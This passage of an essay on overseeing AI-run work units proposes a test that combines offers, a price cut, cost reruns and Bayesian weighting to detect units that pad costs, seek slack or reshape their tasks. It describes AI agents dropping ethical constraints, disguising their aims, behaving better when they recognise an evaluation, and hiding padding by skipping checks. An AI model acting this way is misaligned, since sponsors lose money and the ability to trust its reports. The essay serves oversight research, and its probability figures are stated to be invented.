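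In the transcripts, dividing the work seems to have narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with small jobs, such as financial projections, did them without thinking about the whole proposal, and constraints that nobody had written into those jobs tended to disappear. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. A sponsor who checked only whether the team had completed its assigned tasks would have found nothing wrong.

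The difference between teams and single agents also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news recommender.

The study is evidence that teams can lose part of a remit when they split it up. It isn't evidence for or against reshaping, because Shen and colleagues gave each team one project at a time, with no list of tasks to choose from. They measured the quality and ethics of the result but didn't count the tasks that teams passed on or set themselves.

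Such counts can mislead. In the loan case, a scope log would show the single agent's proposal as one dropped task and one self-set task, exactly like the work of a reshaping unit. The agent gave an ethical reason, but Wang and colleagues found that finance was among the less popular kinds of work, so the agent may instead have disliked the subject. The sponsor could test this by asking for a loan proposal that harms nobody. An agent that objected to the harm should write it, while one that disliked the subject would still have a reason to propose something else.

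## A combined test, worked through on hypothetical units

A sponsor needs a meter to help judge what the work should have cost, a scope log to help judge whether she wanted it, and a way to make the unit choose between a bigger budget, more slack and the work it prefers. The procedure below combines these measurements. It is new, and nobody has tried it on a real unit. The sponsor makes the unit an offer, watches what it does when compute gets cheaper, and compares its metered costs with reruns.

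### Three changes that cost the sponsor the same

The software unit from the worked example does 40 tasks a quarter, 10 of them design and 30 routine. This time the sponsor pays only the minimum cost of $60 a task, or $2,400. She then lets the unit choose one of three changes, or none:

- A: 20 more routine tasks, with $1,200 more budget
- B: $200 more budget for the same 40 tasks
- C: the unit gives up the 30 routine tasks and $1,800 of budget, and another unit does them for $2,000

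| Choice | Unit's budget | Unit's slack | Routine tasks it does | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2,400 | $0 | 30 | $800 |
| A | $3,600 | $0 | 50 | $600 |
| B | $2,600 | $200 | 30 | $600 |
| C | $600 | $0 | 0 | $600 |

On the value curve used earlier, the 20 extra tasks in A are worth $1,000 to the sponsor, so each change leaves her $200 worse off. A budget-maximizing unit should pick A. A slack-seeking unit should pick B, the only choice that gives it any slack, and a reshaping unit should pick C even though it loses three-quarters of its budget. An honest unit should decline all three. A careless unit has no reason to choose consistently.

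The changes are designed to cause the sponsor equal losses, so that concern for her can't explain why a unit prefers one change to another. In the four-way menu suggested earlier, the sponsor lost almost nothing when the routine tasks were handed over, so a unit with even slight concern for her would have tended to choose that option.

She has to tell the unit that each change would cost her $200. Otherwise an honest unit might accept A, reasonably assuming that she wouldn't offer something she didn't want. But she shouldn't show it the whole value curve. *The sponsor strikes back*, which models budget-maximizing and slack-seeking bureaus, concludes that a sponsor gets a better deal by understating her demand.

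The offers also work only if $60 is the true cost of a task. If a task really costs $45, the unit already has $600 of slack, and A would add another $300 while B would add only $200. A slack-seeking unit would pick A and look like a budget-maximizer. This happens whenever the true cost is below $50. If the true cost is above $60, even an honest unit may need the extra money in B. The sponsor should therefore rerun a sample of tasks and correct the budget before making the offers.

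### When the unit gives a strategic answer

A unit that guesses the purpose of the offers may decline them all to look honest, especially if it expects the sponsor to use its choice against it. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) analyzes a version of this problem, in which a principal wants to learn which agents are efficient but is then tempted to worsen their terms. If she breaks a promise, the agents see it and reveal nothing more. A sponsor with several AI-run units should therefore honor, for the full quarter, whichever change a unit picks. That costs her only $200, while a broken promise could make every later offer useless.

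Some units will still hide their aims, so the procedure includes a price cut. Suppose compute gets a sixth cheaper, so 40 tasks now cost $2,000. The sponsor leaves the budget at $2,400 and doesn't mention the difference.

An honest unit returns the $400. A budget-maximizing unit that had declined A can now afford 8 more tasks, but the sponsor will see that she never ordered them. A reshaping unit might spend the money on extra design work, which will show up in the scope log. A slack-seeking unit has to account for the $400 by padding either its report, which the meter will show, or the work itself, which reruns will show.

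The unit could keep up its disguise by returning the money. It would then have passed up $200 of slack in the offer and another $400 after the price cut, and the sponsor would have lost nothing. But it might start padding once it thinks she has stopped checking, so she should repeat the checks at irregular intervals.

She can't afford to check everything. *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989) models a legislature that can accept an agency's budget request, reject it, or pay for an audit and then impose the true cost. The legislature does best to skip the audit when the likely benefit is too small to justify its cost. Rerunning all 40 tasks costs $2,000 and would uncover at most $400 of slack a quarter. Even if she were certain the unit was padding its budget, the audit would take at least five quarters to pay for itself.

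### From choices to probabilities

Suppose the unit picks B and its metered cost stays near $60 a task after the price cut. Both observations fit slack-seeking, but other kinds of unit might sometimes do the same. To weigh the explanations with Bayes' rule, the sponsor multiplies her initial probability for each one by the chance of seeing both observations if it were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

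All the starting probabilities and chances in this table are invented.

| Unit | Before | Chance of picking B | After it picks B | Chance that cost stays near $60 | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 10% | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Careless | 35% | 25% | 48% | 15% | 35% |
| Budget-maximizing | 5% | 10% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Slack-seeking | 5% | 70% | 19% | 60% | 56% |
| Reshaping | 5% | 10% | 3% | 10% | 1% |

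For the slack-seeking unit, the product is 5% times 70%, or 3.5%. The products for all five units add up to 18.25%, so its share is 19%. The honest unit gets a 10% chance of picking B because it might want a safety margin, and the careless one gets 25% because it may choose among the four options at random. Even the slack-seeking unit doesn't always pick B, because language models make mistakes when they choose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences and its decision errors together, from ten kinds of choice test.

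After the unit picks B, carelessness is still the most likely explanation, because careless units were much more common to begin with. After the price cut, slack-seeking becomes the most likely, at 56%. That isn't enough to accuse the unit of padding, but slack-seeking and carelessness together now account for 91% of the probability, so the sponsor knows to look for savings in how the unit does its tasks rather than order fewer of them.

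The result is sensitive to the invented figures. If careless units picked B half the time instead of a quarter, carelessness would end up at 52% and slack-seeking at 42%. The sponsor could get better figures by instructing some copies of the unit to seek slack, others to seek budget and so on, and counting how often each group picks each option. These figures would still be imperfect, because a unit that learned to pad in training may not act like one told to pad.

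Repeating the offer also helps. Given the chances in the table, choosing B three times out of three would multiply the odds of slack-seeking over carelessness by about 22. That assumes the choices are independent, so the sponsor should shuffle the options in case the model favors one position on the list.

### How many tasks the cost check needs

Costs vary from task to task, so a few expensive ones prove nothing. Suppose the sponsor wants to detect cost inflation of 25%, for example $75 for tasks that should cost $60. She compares a group of the unit's tasks with a similar group that fresh agents have done. The number of tasks she needs in each group is roughly

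n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of task costs and d is the difference she wants to detect, both as fractions of the mean. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, s/d is 0.5/0.25, or 2, and n is about 63.

*Methods of sample size calculation in descriptive retrospective burden of illness studies* recommends assuming a ratio of standard deviation to mean when nobody has measured the spread. A ratio of one half is a plausible guess here, because repeated runs of one coding task had a standard deviation of roughly a third of the mean, and differences between tasks add some more variation.

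The unit does 40 tasks a quarter, so the sponsor would need two quarters to collect 63 tasks. The reruns would cost about $3,800, while padding of $15 a task costs her $600 a quarter.

The number of tasks needed rises with the square of s, so it is much larger when a few tasks cost many times the average, as happens with hospital bills. In *Minimally important difference in cost savings*, 6,427 hospital admissions cost $18,418 on average, with a standard deviation of $47,908, or 2.6 times the mean. At that ratio, the sponsor would need about 1,700 tasks in each group.

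Costs can vary far more among coding agents. *TraceLab* (2026) found that their sessions cost $9.70 on average but only $0.61 at the median, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. If these costs are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 16 times the mean. The formula then gives about 63,000 sessions per group, but it is unreliable with tails this heavy.

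Most of that spread comes from mixing trivial sessions with enormous ones, and the sponsor can remove it by comparing each task with a rerun of the same task. She should also compare the logarithms of the costs. According to *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, the standard test, when run on skewed raw data, seldom gives too many false positives but misses more real differences.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that when a coding task was repeated under the same settings, its cost typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 in either direction. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, a pattern that logarithms handle well. If the unit's costs behave like this, the sponsor needs to rerun only about 27 tasks, once each, to detect inflation of 25%. To detect a unit that still uses $60 a task after the price cut, when $50 would be enough, she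 needs to rerun about 40 tasks, which is one quarter's order.

On a log scale, however, the test compares typical tasks. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* describes this as a comparison of medians. If the unit adds $150 to the cost of each of 4 tasks and leaves the other 36 unchanged, the bill rises by 25% but the median barely moves. The sponsor should therefore also look at the most expensive tasks individually.

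The $200 in B is only $5 a task, or about 8%. Even with paired reruns, she would need more than 200 tasks to detect padding that small with the meter, so the offer could expose a unit whose spending looks normal.

### Mixed and inconsistent aims

A unit may want both budget and slack, as in Wyckoff's trade-off. Its choice between A and B then depends on the amounts. A gives it $1,000 more budget than B, and B gives it $200 of slack, so it picks B only if it values a dollar of slack more than five dollars of budget.

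The sponsor can find the exchange rate between slack and budget by changing the size of the offers. If she is willing to lose $450 instead of $200, A becomes 30 extra tasks with $1,800 more budget, and B becomes an extra $450. A now gives the unit $1,350 more budget than B but $450 less slack. A unit that picked A in the smaller offer and picks B in this one values a dollar of slack at three to five dollars of budget. She could use C in the same way, by changing how many routine tasks the unit may hand over.

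This works only if the unit's choices are reasonably consistent, and they may not be. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single set of values could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about a unit's own aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a trained system, and warns against reading a stable set of preferences into the results. If rewording the offer reverses the unit's choice, the sponsor should stop looking for an exchange rate and judge the unit by its spending.

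A unit's choices can also be consistent without affecting its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The ranking predicted 94% of the model's further choices between outcomes but had no reliable effect on the quality of its work. The sponsor should therefore watch what happens to the $200 after a unit picks B. If the money comes back unspent, the unit probably wanted a margin.

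### Agents and units with different aims

If a lead agent honestly declines every offer while its subagents pad their work, it isn't obvious whose aims the test measures. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group of agents as one agent, and raises the possibility that simple systems could form a "super-agent" with goals that none of its members has.

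The sponsor's remedies apply to the whole unit, so she should test the whole unit by putting the offer through its normal process for budget decisions and metering every subagent. She shouldn't assume that the team will behave like one agent tested alone, because Shen and colleagues found differences between teams and single agents. In their study, adding simple reviews to the teams' work didn't close the gap in ethics, so asking another agent to check the lead's answer may not be enough either.

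If the lead declines the extra money but the reruns show padding, the sponsor can replace the lead and keep the subagents. If the padding continues, it must come from the subagents or from how they divide the work. Some units may have no common aim, and a label such as "slack-seeking" would then describe only how this combination of agents behaves. The sponsor would have to repeat the test whenever she changed the team.

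### A unit that recognizes the test

An offer in which every change hurts the sponsor looks much like a test of honesty. Whether that affects the unit's choice depends on what it thinks the sponsor is testing. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong.

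One recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, seems especially sensitive to being told that its behavior is measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as tentative, with a task that tempted the model to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

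Anthropic's audits also support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed.

The sponsor can make the offers less conspicuous by including them in the ordinary quarterly budget, with real money. The price cut is harder to recognize as a test, since providers lower their prices for their own reasons. She can also measure whether the unit behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, by adding a sentence to some offers saying that she is checking for padding, and an unrelated sentence of the same length to others. If the unit declines more often when she mentions padding, its refusals are weak evidence of honesty.

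A unit that suspects every offer would decline with either sentence, just as an honest unit would, so the offers would not distinguish the two. The sponsor would have to rely on the unit's metered work in quarters when she had offered it nothing.

### Quality changes that hide cost changes

A slack-seeking unit could add $15 of padding to each task and skip $15 worth of checking. The metered cost would still be $60, the same as for reruns that included the checks but not the padding, so comparing costs alone would not reveal the padding or the skipped checks.

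The sponsor could have judges compare the unit's work with the reruns without knowing which is which. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used panels of three AI judges, who saw each pair in both orders. The judges could detect differences in effort, since work done under an explicit instruction to try hard won about 77% of decided comparisons. But they also tended to favor longer texts in three of the four kinds of writing, so a unit might score better by padding its reports.

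Planting known bugs is a safer check for a software unit, because extra text doesn't help it find them. But the check needs many tasks. With one bug per task, reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 tasks in each group. The 63 tasks from the cost calculation would be enough only if the rate fell to about 70%. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* planned 544 runs per condition to detect a 10-point change in success.

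The sponsor could plant several bugs in each task, but a unit that skips its checks on a task will probably miss all of them, so five bugs in one task provide less evidence than one bug in each of five tasks. At 40 tasks a quarter, a unit that trimmed a little checking from every task could go undetected for more than a year.
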